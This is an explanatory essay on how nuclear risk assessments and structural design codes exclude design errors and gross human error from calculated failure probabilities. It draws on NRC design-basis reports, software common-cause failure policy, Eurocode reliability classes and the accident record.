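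If the analyst adds a credence of 1 in 1,000 that a design error disables the main system, that system's expected failure probability rises to 1.1 in 1,000. Losing the backup then raises the plant's core damage frequency from 9.1 to 20 in a million, so the backup's worth is now 2.2. The backup's own design and reliability have not changed. It looked unimportant only because the analyst was too confident in the main system. This matters for relaxed testing of the kind the NRC allowed at Comanche Peak.

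### After someone finds an error

Once an inspector measures the pipe and finds it too narrow, the analyst no longer needs a credence that the fault exists. Analysts then measure how close the plant came to an accident while the fault was there, using the conditional core damage probability. This is the probability of core damage given the events that occurred or the conditions that existed at the plant.

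If the initiating event in the example had occurred while a design error disabled the safety system, and there were no backup, the conditional probability of core damage would be 1. If an inspector finds the error before any such event, the analyst multiplies the raised core damage frequency by the time the error was present. Six months at about 0.01 per year gives 0.005, or 5 in 1,000. The NRC's program for studying near misses treats anything above 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor to an accident.

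In this calculation, NRC analysts usually count at most one year of exposure, so a pipe that has been too narrow since the plant was built 20 years ago gets the same score as one that has been too narrow for 12 months. The limit makes sense for comparing findings from different inspections, but it understates how long the public was at risk. The calculation also covers only errors that someone has found, and it adds nothing to the plant's predicted core damage frequency once the plant has corrected them.

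### Safeguards outside the calculation

Reactor engineers guarded against design errors before anyone calculated a core damage frequency. According to the 1984 status report, they traditionally settled safety questions with conservative calculations and defense in depth, partly because they were cautious about what they did not know. PRA later supplemented these methods. Siu and colleagues stress that its results are never the sole basis for an NRC decision, and Thadani told the commissioners in 1999 that defense in depth was critical where analysts did not know how to quantify an uncertainty.

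Quality assurance is meant to keep errors out of the design. Federal rules require someone other than the designer to check the design of safety equipment. This should catch arithmetic errors, but a checker who learned the same wrong method as the designer is likely to approve the mistake.

Safety margins make small errors harmless. If an engineer specifies a pipe that can carry 20 percent more water than the plant needs, a 10 percent mistake in the calculation doesn't matter. The extra capacity doesn't help if someone has connected the pipe to the wrong tank.

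Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must work even if any one part fails. Plants install a second pump to meet this criterion, but the second pump does not help if the pipe both pumps share is too narrow.

Defense in depth offers more protection, provided the layers differ from each other. The NRC's general design criteria call for a reactor's protection system to use, as far as practical, different principles of operation. In the pump example, a separate cooling system with its own pipe and a failure probability of 1 in 100 would cut the suspect pipe's risk from 50 in a million per year to 0.5 in a million, as long as the two systems do not share a design error.

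Finally, NRC teams inspect the engineering at each plant. They choose a sample of components, partly by their importance measures, and check the calculations behind them against the installed equipment. Risk achievement worth suits this purpose because it indicates where a hidden error would do the most damage. Equipment with a low ranking gets less scrutiny, however, even if it ranks low only because of an error elsewhere.

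The traditional safeguards alone don't prove that a plant is safe. Regulators used to assume that if a plant could survive a standard list of severe events, such as the break of a large pipe, the remaining risk was negligible. Fleming recalls that the Reactor Safety Study refuted this by showing that nearly all the risk came from accidents beyond the list. These accidents were far more frequent than regulators had expected, because regulators had assumed that several independent systems would all have to fail. The safeguards also come with no estimate of how many design errors each one stops, so nobody can tell from a core damage frequency how much risk from design errors remains.

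### Digital control software

Software is the hardest case for this arrangement, because almost all its faults are design errors. Reactors have about four redundant channels that monitor the plant and shut it down if something is wrong. If all the channels run the same program, one bug can disable all of them.

Regulators worried about shared failures long before they had to license software. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for them, and in 1971 it told applicants, in its design criteria, to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which its staff use to review digital systems, quotes that phrase and applies it to hidden defects in software and hardware. Most digital systems are too complex to test completely, and a bug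 may either stop a safety system from acting or set it off when nothing is wrong.

According to the guidance, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are, although engineers can work out their consequences. Yet the agency also classes them as "beyond design basis", a term its glossary uses for accidents that designers judged too unlikely to consider fully. The classification therefore depends on judging the probability to be low, even though the NRC doesn't think anyone can calculate it. The classification also allows applicants to analyze a software failure with realistic assumptions, while the standard accident analysis uses deliberately pessimistic ones.

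The basic method is to assume that the software fails in every channel just as an accident begins, and to check whether the plant still stays within safety limits. For the disturbances that engineers expect during a plant's life, the radiation release must not exceed 10 percent of the usual dose guideline. For rarer accidents, it must not exceed the full guideline, and the containment must hold. If the plant doesn't meet these limits, the applicant can add a diverse means of doing the software's job, such as a simpler shutdown system that doesn't run the same program, or manual controls wired in downstream of the software, where it can't interfere. The backup need not meet the full standard for safety equipment, but it has to be reliable and unlikely to share the software's fault.

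From 1993 the NRC required a diverse backup whenever a software failure could disable a safety function. In 2022 its staff asked for more flexibility, arguing that digital design methods and risk assessments had matured enough to let applicants use risk information for the most important systems too (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners approved the request with edits in May 2023, and Veil (2023) sent the staff the new policy in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

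| | Policy from 1993 | Policy from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of each assumed software failure | Realistic assumptions | Realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach, or both |
| If the failure could disable a safety function | The applicant must provide a diverse backup | The applicant may instead show that other measures prevent or limit the failure, or that it adds little risk |
| Separate manual controls in the control room | Mandatory | Mandatory, unless the applicant proposes an approach that is comparably safe |

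The commissioners made the exception for manual controls. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, had wanted risk information to count for those controls too. Dorman's staff thought this impractical, because without separate controls the operators could not run critical safety functions by hand after the software failed.

Even under the new policy, applicants have to use a bounding, or deliberately high, probability for software failure. They can't substitute their own figure and defend it by pointing to good programming. Dorman explained that there was too little experience to give confidence in such figures, and that current PRA models couldn't compare software design techniques.

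In the earlier example, a plant might replace the controls of its safety system with digital ones and assume that the software causes the system to fail on 1 demand in 1,000. This assumption adds 10 in a million per year to the core damage frequency, doubling it. An increase of that size is at the top of the range that Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats as small. A diverse backup that fails 1 time in 100 would reduce the increase to 0.1 in a million. Dorman said the staff would be unable to approve a claim that careful programming had lowered the software's failure probability to 1 in 100,000. The NRC would accept the argument for a backup more readily, because its policy favors protection that works whatever the bug turns out to be.

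The bounding value includes a design error in the core damage frequency, which the rest of a PRA rarely does. But the value is only as sound as the argument that the true probability is lower, and for a new program there is little operating experience to support that argument.

The NRC is still loosening its rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing regulations. A narrower draft from November 2026 covers digital upgrades that plants make without prior NRC approval. In 2018 the NRC said its guidance on such changes was "not directed toward" replacements of reactor protection systems. The draft would remove earlier wording that the agency now says gave the mistaken impression that plants could not make these replacements without approval (Headwaters Wire, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade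 licensing guidance*, 2026). The draft is open for comment until late December.

If the NRC adopts the draft, some utilities could replace a reactor's shutdown controls without asking the NRC first, provided the change meets the existing legal tests. The draft describes the guidance's qualitative assessments as a way to address software common-cause failure. The utility's own engineers would then have to judge how likely the software is to fail in every channel at once, a probability that Dorman's staff did not trust anyone to calculate.

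## How structural engineering separates gross human error from the reliability index

Structural engineers also leave design errors out of their calculated failure probabilities, but more openly than reactor analysts do. Their codes state that the calculation excludes human error, and recommend checks to catch it. The excluded mistakes, called gross errors, are those in design or construction that take a structure outside the assumptions of its safety calculation. For example, an engineer may not realize that an office will hold heavy equipment, or a builder may use 20 mm reinforcing bars where the drawings call for 40 mm.

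### The reliability index

A structural safety calculation starts from a limit state, the boundary between a structure that does its job and one that has failed. For collapse, engineers compare the structure's resistance, R, with the effect of the loads on it, E. The safety margin is R − E, and the structure fails if the margin is zero or less. Nobody knows either quantity exactly, so engineers give each one a probability distribution. The failure probability, Pf, is the chance that the structure fails during a stated period, such as 50 years.

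The reliability index, β, expresses the same probability on a more convenient scale. If the margin follows a normal distribution, β is the mean margin divided by its standard deviation, so it measures how many standard deviations the average margin lies above failure. The general definition comes from JCSS's *Reliability*, a chapter of the Probabilistic Model Code that the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an expert group founded in 1972, wrote for engineers who want to design by probability:

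β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A β of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000, and a β of 4.3 to about 9 in a million. (This β has nothing to do with the beta factor in nuclear assessments.)

Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, works through an example of a steel member. The steel yields at 380 newtons per square millimeter on average, with a standard deviation of 25. The stress from the loads averages 230, with a standard deviation of 43. The mean margin is therefore 150, and its standard deviation is √(25² + 43²), or about 50. Dividing the mean margin by its standard deviation gives a β of 3.02, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in 1,000.

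Most of the spread in these distributions is ordinary variation. Steel differs from batch to batch, and nobody can predict the worst storm of the next 50 years. Engineers also allow for having tested only a limited number of samples, and for formulas that don't match reality exactly. For the formulas, they divide the actual strength of structural parts by the predicted strength and treat the ratio as another uncertain quantity.

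Few engineers calculate β for an ordinary building. Under the building code, they multiply the expected loads and divide the expected strengths by partial factors, which are safety factors for each source of uncertainty. Code writers choose these factors so that typical designs reach a target β.

Thoft-Christensen describes a gross error as a discrete event that changes which probability model applies. An unusually weak batch of steel is still covered by the original model. In his example, a builder uses a lower grade of steel by mistake, and the mean yield strength drops from 380 to 280. The strength still varies as before, but around the lower mean. The reliability index β falls from 3.02 to 1.00, and the failure probability rises to 0.16. The designer, who doesn't know about the mistake, would still calculate β as 3.02.

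The full failure probability has to cover both cases:

P(failure) = P(no gross error) × P(failure, given no gross error) + P(gross error) × P(failure, given a gross error).

β describes only the chance of failure given no gross error. If the wrong steel has a 1 in 100 chance of going unnoticed, the total for this member is 0.99 × 0.0013 + 0.01 × 0.16, or about 2.9 in 1,000. That is more than twice the calculated figure.

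### What the codes ask for instead

In the Probabilistic Model Code, targets for the reliability index β apply to structures "as designed (not as built)". According to JCSS's *Target Reliability*, these targets don't cover failures due to human error or ignorance, and they are conditional on quality assurance meant to avoid gross errors. The engineer therefore calculates the probability of failure on the assumption that the checks have worked.

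The European standard for the basis of structural design is equally direct. In BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition, an annex on reliability explains that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the partial factors don't consider. Another annex recommends supervision and inspection to eliminate failures from gross errors. It sorts structures into three classes by the consequences of a collapse:

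| Class | Typical structures | Minimum β over 50 years | Calculated failure probability | Minimum check of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Farm storage buildings, greenhouses | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 | By the person who prepared it |
| RC2 | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | By someone else, under the organization's procedure |
| RC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 9 in a million | By a different organization |

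Inspection on site follows the same pattern, from self-inspection for greenhouses to an outside inspector for concert halls. The annex doesn't estimate how many errors each level of checking should catch, so an engineer can't tell how much the actual risk differs between a self-checked design and an independently checked one. Engineers may raise the design loads for an RC3 structure by 10 percent, but the annex's other measures, such as better checking, are normally preferred.

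European countries are now replacing this standard. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) will supersede the older British edition completely in March 2028. It still handles gross human error separately from the reliability index. The design rules assume that qualified and experienced people design the structure, that skilled people build it under adequate control and supervision, and that the owner maintains it and uses it as intended. An annex gives guidance on meeting these assumptions. The international standard ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures*, also puts quality management in an annex, apart from its provisions on target failure probabilities.

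Checks sometimes fail, so the codes also require robustness, meaning that damage to one part should not bring down the whole structure. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, explains robustness as the profession's answer to hazards that engineers have overlooked. He thinks unforeseeable hazards are very rare, and that forgotten, neglected or underestimated ones matter more. Robustness suits gross errors because it doesn't depend on knowing what went wrong. A building that can lose a column without collapsing will survive whether the cause was a truck impact or a calculation error, though the protection is weaker when the same error affects every column.

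### Why the probability is notional

BSI's 2002 edition describes failure probabilities and the corresponding β values as "only notional values", useful for setting the factors in codes and for comparing structures. They need not match actual failure rates, so a failure probability of 7 in 100,000 over 50 years does not mean that exactly 7 in every 100,000 ordinary buildings will collapse in that time.

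This is partly because β excludes gross error and partly because its inputs follow conventions. The same annex states that the calculations behind its targets used normal distributions for variable loads "for simplicity", although extreme-value distributions would have been more appropriate. A different convention would have given the same building a different β.

The targets also come from tradition more than from a judgment about how many collapses society should accept. The code writers based most of the European partial factors mainly on long building experience. In the general method Thoft-Christensen describes, code writers calculate the failure probabilities of components designed to existing codes, check that even the least reliable ones have performed well in service, and use a weighted average as the target for the new code. A β of 3.8 then means roughly that a design is as safe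 as accepted practice when both are measured by the same conventional calculation.

As with changes to a reactor, leaving errors out of the comparison does little harm if the old and new designs are equally prone to them. But engineers are more likely to make mistakes with an unfamiliar type of structure, so a familiar office block and an experimental roof could have the same β even though the roof is riskier.

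Thadani's objection to assigning probabilities to design errors can't explain why structural engineers exclude gross error, because they already treat their probabilities as degrees of belief. The JCSS describes the probabilities this way in its preface to the Probabilistic Model Code, and says they are at best "best estimates" of relative frequencies.

Vrouwenvelder accepts that this kind of probability could in principle cover every uncertainty, including human error. In practice, he writes, reliability analysis and quality assurance have remained separate. The difficulty is finding usable numbers. Ellingwood (1987), in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, pointed out that the newest probability-based design methods still ignored errors, even though most structural failures were caused by errors rather than chance variation in loads and materials. He argued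 that any meaningful attempt to reduce failures would have to deal with errors, and examined why they are so hard to write into a design code. One obstacle is the variety of possible mistakes, which Thoft-Christensen calls almost unlimited.

### Ditlevsen's two numbers

In *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983), the Danish engineer Ove Ditlevsen argued that engineers should state a structure's safety as two numbers. The first is the theoretical failure probability, which disregards gross errors, and the second is some measure of how prone the structure is to failure from gross errors.

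Ditlevsen was responding to engineers who wanted a single measure of safety. David Blockley and Colin Brown had proposed in the 1970s to include judgments about error in safety assessments. Brown did so with fuzzy sets, which represent vague categories by letting an item belong to a set to a degree. An assessor might judge, for instance, that a firm's checking belongs to the set of "thorough" checking to degree 0.7. This number measures how well the word fits and is not a probability, since the assessor may know exactly how the firm checks its work. An analyst can then use rules to combine such degrees and adjust the calculated failure probability. Blockley and Ditlevsen argued about the effect of errors on safety in a series of papers and published replies in 1980 and 1981.

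There is a good argument for a single measure, because someone deciding whether to cross a bridge cares how likely it is to fall, whatever the cause. A calculated figure that omits the main cause of collapse could mislead that person, and so could a pair of numbers if nobody explains how to weigh them.

Ditlevsen replied that the theoretical failure probability and the proneness to error are independent variables, and that finding the best design means choosing a value for each. This is plausible because engineers control them by different means. They can lower the theoretical failure probability by using more steel, and the proneness to error by hiring better staff or adding a check. Merging the two numbers would hide which one needs attention. It would also mix a calculation that other engineers can reproduce with a judgment they might not share.

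Thoft-Christensen tested part of this idea with a simple model of how strong a structure should be to minimize expected total cost, assuming that a collapse costs 20 times as much as the structure. As long as checking keeps gross errors below 2 percent of cases, the best strength hardly depends on whether the designer allows for errors. At 5 percent, moderate errors make a stronger structure worthwhile, but ignoring errors raises the expected total cost by at most 15 percent. He concludes that under many conditions engineers can decide how much to spend on preventing errors separately from how strong to make the structure. The numbers are invented, though, and 15 percent of the total cost of a large bridge would be a large sum.

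The reliability index β and the probability of gross error are probably not fully independent. Thoft-Christensen observes elsewhere that codes become harder to use as they become more scientific, which raises the risk that engineers will misinterpret them. More refined rules could then improve a design's calculated β while making a mistake in the design more likely. Simpler rules might require a little more steel but prevent some errors.

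Ditlevsen's pair of numbers also can't always rank two structures by safety. Suppose one office building has a β of 3.8 and only its own designer has checked it, while another has a β of 3.3 and an independent firm has checked it. The first building is better on β but worse on proneness to error. To decide which is safer, an engineer has to convert proneness to error into a probability of failure. Once both numbers are probabilities, the engineer can add them, much as Everett and Dezfuli later did to get a single figure for spacecraft, and can still report them separately.

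European practice doesn't go as far as Ditlevsen's proposal. Engineers have a β and a supervision class for each building, but the class records only who checks the design, not how likely the design is to contain a mistake.

### Models of design and checking error

Several engineers have tried to quantify gross errors. *Effect of Human Error on Structural Safety* (Nowak, 1979) took a probabilistic approach to gross errors in buildings. *Sensitivity Analysis for Structural Errors* (Nowak and Carr, 1985) calculated sensitivity functions for several practical cases, relating the size of an error to the resulting loss of safety. The aim was to direct checking at errors with large consequences.

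For Thoft-Christensen's steel member, a mistake that makes the steel 10 percent weaker on average, with nothing else changed, raises the failure probability from 1.3 to about 12 in 1,000. If the designer instead underestimates the average load by 10 percent, it rises to only about 5 in 1,000. A checker with time to examine just one of these should examine the steel, unless load mistakes are much more common. A sensitivity function doesn't measure how common each mistake is, and neither does risk achievement worth in a nuclear assessment.

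Nessim and Jordaan (1985), in *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*, modeled how often errors occur and how many survive checking. They used a binomial distribution for separate tasks, such as the steps of a calculation. If a design takes 200 steps and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake, the expected number of mistakes is two, and the chance of none is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. For continuous work, such as a long weld, they used a Poisson process with an average error rate per unit of production. They treated checking as a series of trials, each of which either finds an error or misses it.

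Simple versions of these models assume that the trials are independent. Nessim and Jordaan replaced this with a weaker assumption, exchangeability, under which the order of the trials doesn't matter but the results can still be related because nobody knows the true error rate. This makes repeated checks less reassuring. Suppose a checker finds either 90 percent of errors or 50 percent, and the two are equally likely. A single check then misses 30 percent of errors on average. Two independent checks would miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. But if the same person does both, the expected share missed is (0.1² + 0.5²) / 2, or 13 percent, because an error that the first check misses is evidence that the checker is poor. With three checks, the expected share is about 3 percent if they are independent and 6 percent if the same person does them all. This supports the Eurocode's advice to have another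 organization check the riskiest structures.

Such models need real error rates, which Robert Melchers and Mark Stewart gathered by giving people small design tasks and recording their mistakes. Melchers found that calculation mistakes either put the answer off by a varying amount or misplace the decimal point, making the answer ten times too large or too small. Stewart then divided a whole design into successive steps and simulated it many times on a computer, with mistakes occurring at random.

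Researchers at two Dutch universities extended this approach. de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building. Their model has four steps:

1. Choose the design process to study and set its boundaries.
2. Give each basic task, such as looking up a rule or calculating a formula, a probability of error and a range of sizes for the error.
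3. Run through the whole design many times, with errors occurring at random, to find the distribution of strengths that result.
4. Compare each simulated strength with a random load, and count how often the beam fails.

The error probabilities depend on how routine a task is. An almost automatic calculation goes wrong about 1 time in 39,000, but one that requires reasoning from basic knowledge goes wrong about 1 time in 50. In the simulation, 78 percent of designs were free of error when nobody checked them. The share rose to 85 percent when designers checked their own work, and to 89 percent when a superior checked it too.

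Supervision had a larger effect on failures than these percentages suggest. For an experienced designer, it reduced the simulated failure probability of a beam in a frame from 1.1 to 0.3 in 1,000, and that of a single beam from 5.2 to 1.0 in 1,000. It did this largely by catching the errors that left too little steel in the concrete. About one supervised design in ten still contained an error, but most of these did no harm. Experience mattered much less, since an inexperienced designer without supervision produced failure probabilities of 1.3 and 5.4 in 1,000. (At one point de Haan and colleagues write that knowledge had the larger effect, but their own figures show the reverse.)

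These figures are unreliable as actual failure rates. The error probabilities come mainly from studies of people operating equipment, and de Haan and colleagues halved them to fit design work. The simulated checker reconsiders a result only if it falls outside a plausible range, and lets it through after two more tries. De Haan and colleagues treat the results as useful only for comparing one design process with another, and call for calibration against real cases. The codes restrict β in the same way, so neither the number for strength nor the number for error is meant to predict how many buildings will fall down.

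### A stronger beam or a better check

Even rough estimates of the risk from gross errors can change a decision. In an invented example, an office building has a β of 3.8, so its calculated failure probability is 7.2 in 100,000. There is a 1 in 100 chance that its design contains an undetected gross error, and such an error causes collapse 1 time in 20. Errors therefore add 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000, to the probability of failure, which is about seven times the calculated probability. The owner can afford either a stronger structure with a β of 4.3 or an extra check that halves the number of undetected errors.

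| | Failure without a gross error | Failure from a gross error | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 7.2 in 100,000 | 50 in 100,000 | 57.2 in 100,000 | |
| Raise β to 4.3 | 0.9 in 100,000 | 50 in 100,000 | 50.9 in 100,000 | 11% |
| Halve the errors | 7.2 in 100,000 | 25 in 100,000 | 32.2 in 100,000 | 44% |

Raising β cuts the calculated probability of failure by a factor of more than eight but makes the building only slightly safer. Extra strength of this kind could never reduce the total probability of failure by more than 13 percent. An engineer who looked only at β would still choose the stronger structure over the extra check, because the check leaves β unchanged.

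If other things stay the same, the stronger structure becomes the better choice once the chance of an undetected error falls below about 1 in 400. An owner who already pays for excellent checking may therefore get more from extra steel.

It also depends on the kind of error. The table assumes that a stronger structure containing an error is as likely to collapse as a weaker one containing the same error, which is often untrue. Suppose the designer of Thoft-Christensen's steel member had specified steel about 7 percent stronger, enough to raise β from 3.02 to 3.52. A mix-up that lowered the average strength by 100 would then cause failure about 7 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. With a 1 in 100 chance of the mix-up, the stronger steel reduces the total failure probability by about 69 percent, while a check that halves the mix-ups reduces it by only 27 percent.

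Extra strength helps in that case because the member fails in the way its designer planned for. Thoft-Christensen separates such failures from failures in ways nobody considered, such as a beam that buckles sideways because the designer forgot that it could. Stronger steel does little for that beam, since buckling depends mostly on stiffness and a stronger grade is hardly any stiffer. A checker who asks about buckling could easily prevent the failure.

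Engineers who have compared raising the partial factors with more checking tend to favor checking. Thoft-Christensen concludes from analyses of past failures that small increases in the partial factors would not have prevented most of them, and recommends spending relatively more on control and inspection. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as the European codes were being introduced, warned that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk. They argued that adjusting the factors mainly affects cost and how well a building performs in use, while gross error is the greatest danger to the public.

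## What happened where design errors were left out of the calculation

Reactor analysts and structural engineers leave most design errors out of the probabilities they calculate. If those errors add much risk, the operating record should contain signs of it, such as faults found in inspections, near misses, or more accidents than the calculations predict. Nuclear power, construction and the American Space Shuttle all have records long enough to check.

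### What American plants reported

After design problems emerged at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and elsewhere in 1995, NRC managers asked for a count of such problems across the industry. The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) gives the results. A plant's design basis consists of the functions its equipment must perform and the limits its designers assumed. A plant had to report any condition that took it outside its design basis, seriously weakened its safety barriers or left it in a state that nobody had analyzed.

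American plants filed more than 3,100 such reports from 1985 to 1997, about 240 a year. For 1997 the NRC's staff read every event report by hand and found 563 design-basis issues among 1,975 reports. Plants traced about 70 percent of these issues at least partly to errors in the original design. They also blamed bad procedures (28 percent), human error (23 percent) and later modifications (14 percent), often naming more than one cause.

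Most of these issues were minor. The staff screened 449 of them for risk, leaving out 114 that concerned earthquakes or fires because the risk methods for those were too uncertain. They counted 99 issues, or 22 percent, as potentially significant because each affected equipment important to risk at plants of that type, in a way related to why the equipment was important. The others had little or no bearing on risk, and some were only gaps in the paperwork. The screen was deliberately broad, and the NRC expected a closer look at each plant to show that most of the 99 were not significant. The faulty equipment was not needed in an emergency in any of the 99 cases.

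The screen could also have missed serious faults. Its list of important equipment came largely from the plants' own risk assessments, which assume that designs are sound. As the earlier backup system example showed, equipment can look unimportant only because analysts trust something else too much. The screen would have excluded a design error in that backup.

The NRC's program for studying near misses offers a better test. It counts an event or condition as an accident precursor if the conditional core damage probability was at least 1 in a million. Only three of the 563 design-basis issues in 1997, about 0.5 percent, reached that level, but design-basis issues were involved in three of the five precursors that year. They were also involved in three of the 14 "important" precursors from 1992 to 1997, which had a conditional probability of at least 1 in 10,000.

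With so few events, the underlying shares are very uncertain. Three out of five is compatible with a true share of 15 to 95 percent, and three out of 14 with 5 to 51 percent. The three design-basis issues among the 14 were also some of the milder events, contributing about 5 percent of the sum of the conditional probabilities. Over 70 percent comes from two events that involved no such issue, an accidental loss of reactor coolant at Wolf Creek in 1994 and a loss of grid power at Catawba in 1996.

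### Did the search find most of the risk?

The yearly totals, like the quarterly counts described earlier, depended heavily on how hard people looked. Plants reported 194 design-basis issues in 1995, 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997. In 1996 and 1997 the NRC sent design inspection teams to plants and asked every plant owner to explain how it kept its plant within the design basis. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts reported 21 issues from 1990 to 1997, 17 of them in 1997, many as a direct result of one in-depth inspection.

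Across plants, the number of issues reported from 1995 to 1997 correlated at 0.73 with the hours NRC engineering inspectors spent there. Inspection alone may not explain the correlation, because the NRC chose plants for design inspections partly for their poor engineering ratings. The analysis also left out plants with five or fewer issues. Still, of the 20 plants that reported no issues in 1997, 13 had received less than the median inspection hours, and many had designs similar to plants that did report some. The NRC expected that thorough inspections there would have found more.

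The same record can also be read as reassuring, because the share of reports that were precursors fell from about 8 percent in 1991 to 0.5 percent in 1997, even as the number of reports rose. The NRC suggests that earlier reviews may already have found many of the most serious errors, though the fall also partly reflects changes in how the agency selected and modeled precursors. The heavily searched plants support this reading to some extent. The 11 plants with the most issues from 1990 to 1997 reported 589 in total, of which eight were precursors. Crystal River 3 in Florida reported 93, the most of any plant, and none was a precursor.

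The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside technical advisers, wrote to the agency's chairman in September 2000 that "the risk contribution of design faults revealed by operational experience is limited" (*Causes and Significance of Design Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*). The committee was working from a draft with slightly different figures, in which 19 percent of issues were potentially significant. It recommended narrowing the reporting rule so that plants would file fewer trivial reports, and said this would not affect safety.

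I think the letter concludes too much from the small fraction of design-basis issues that were serious. That fraction shows that a typical issue is harmless, but the contribution of design errors to risk is the share of all risk that comes from them. In the 1997 figures, three of five precursors involved design errors. The committee also limits its conclusion to faults that experience has revealed. A plant that nobody had searched thoroughly could have the same errors as other plants without adding to the count.

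### A narrow pipe and a clogged strainer

Some of the worst design errors were in equipment that plants never use in normal operation. After a large pipe break at a pressurized-water reactor such as Haddam Neck in Connecticut, pumps first inject cooling water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they draw water that has collected in the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment building, and recirculate it for as long as the fuel needs cooling.

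In August 1996 the plant found that its pumps might not have enough pressure at their inlets during recirculation. If the pressure there drops too low, water begins to boil inside the pump and the flow can collapse. Lochbaum's list of faults for the commissioners included undersized emergency cooling pipes at Haddam Neck, apparently the same problem, since narrower pipes lose more pressure to friction. Routine pump tests could not easily have exposed it, because plants don't flood the containment to test a pump.

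The NRC put the conditional core damage probability at 1.1 in 10,000. If its analysts counted only one year of exposure, their usual limit, and the pipes had been too narrow since the plant opened in 1968, the total over 28 years is about 3 in 1,000. That is as high as the figure for Wolf Creek in 1994, the worst event among the 14. The earlier severity comparison, in which design-basis issues contributed only 5 percent, therefore probably understates the risk they had posed to the public.

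The recirculated water also has to pass through strainers that keep debris out of the pumps. Water and steam jetting from a broken pipe can strip insulation from nearby pipes, and the shreds can wash down and clog the strainers. The NRC warned plants about this in May 1988 and had sent 11 notices and bulletins on the problem by May 1997. One followed the partial plugging of strainers at a foreign boiling-water reactor in 1992. In 1993, the Perry plant in Ohio had a clogging problem that could have compromised long-term cooling after an accident. At the end of 2000, the NRC had still not settled the question for pressurized-water reactors and had just funded a three-year study.

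Perry's event is one of the 14 important precursors, but the NRC marked it as not involving a design-basis issue. Anyone who regards a strainer that clogs in the accident it was built for as a design error would count four out of 14 instead of three. (The NRC's own text gives four in one sentence, without explaining why.)

### Cutting tests and inspections

Lochbaum argued that these omissions made the calculated core damage frequencies too low, because the assessments assumed emergency equipment would work when it might not. He pointed to nine reactors that stayed shut throughout 1997 while their owners repaired safety equipment. Each had a risk assessment that assumed the plant met all its safety requirements. He objected most to the NRC using the optimistic results to let plants test and inspect safety equipment less often, and he wanted the agency to stop until the assessments were corrected.

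At the 1999 briefing, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan answered part of this by pointing out that traditional safety analysis, which checks without probabilities whether a plant survives a set of specified accidents, also takes the design for granted. At Big Rock Point, a traditional analysis would also have assumed that the severed pipe worked. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's transcript, Lochbaum accepted that the shared assumption wouldn't matter if the agency were only exchanging one method for another, but said the new approach also brought less testing and inspection.

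McGaffigan suggested that risk assessment could also lead to more checking. People had not checked the pipe at Big Rock Point because it was so hard to reach, and a risk assessment that ranked it as critical might have led them to inspect it. The analysis at Comanche Peak gives this some support. It relaxed the testing of valves and reduced requirements for 12 of the plant's 33 pumps, but it raised them for 25 components that the engineering codes had not covered.

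Lochbaum's argument is stronger when the NRC cuts design inspections than when it cuts routine tests. A routine test shows whether a valve still opens, so running it half as often would lose little information about whether the pipe next to it was designed correctly. Design inspections, however, led to much of the increase in reports. McGaffigan showed that the old method also missed design errors, but gave no reason to think that fewer inspections would be safe.

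### Fukushima and the count of accidents

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and its emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the site, which the owner had prepared for waves of about 6 meters. The water disabled most of the generators and the electrical switchgear, and the fuel in three reactors melted. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running and supplied two other reactors, which were not damaged.

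Low sea defenses are a fixed fault that does harm only when a large enough wave arrives, so an analyst could multiply the credence that the defenses are too low by the chance of such a wave, as in the earlier software example. It is debatable whether this was a design error, because the defenses worked as designed and the mistake was in the estimate of the hazard. But the consequences were those of a shared design error, because several redundant generators had the same weakness and failed together.

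Critics of risk assessment made two complaints afterward, according to Siu and colleagues, whose guide grew out of an NRC project to answer them. One was that the assessments had not predicted the kind of accident that happened. The other was that accidents were happening much more often than the assessments implied. Siu and colleagues collect several estimates based on accident counts, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as an accident:

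| Basis of the estimate | Accidents | Core damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| World power reactors, with early and minor cases included | 11 | 8 in 10,000 |
| World power reactors, with questionable cases removed | 6 | 4 in 10,000 |
| World power reactors, severe accidents only, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 2 in 10,000 |
| American light-water reactors only | 1 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Risk assessments of 61 American reactors (median) | none counted | 5 in 100,000 |

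The American record is consistent with the assessments. If the true frequency were 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in the 3,840 reactor-years that Siu and colleagues count would be about 17 percent, and there has been one, at Three Mile Island. The worldwide record fits less well. At the same frequency, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4 percent. But the world's reactors include designs such as Chernobyl's, which the American assessments were not meant to describe.

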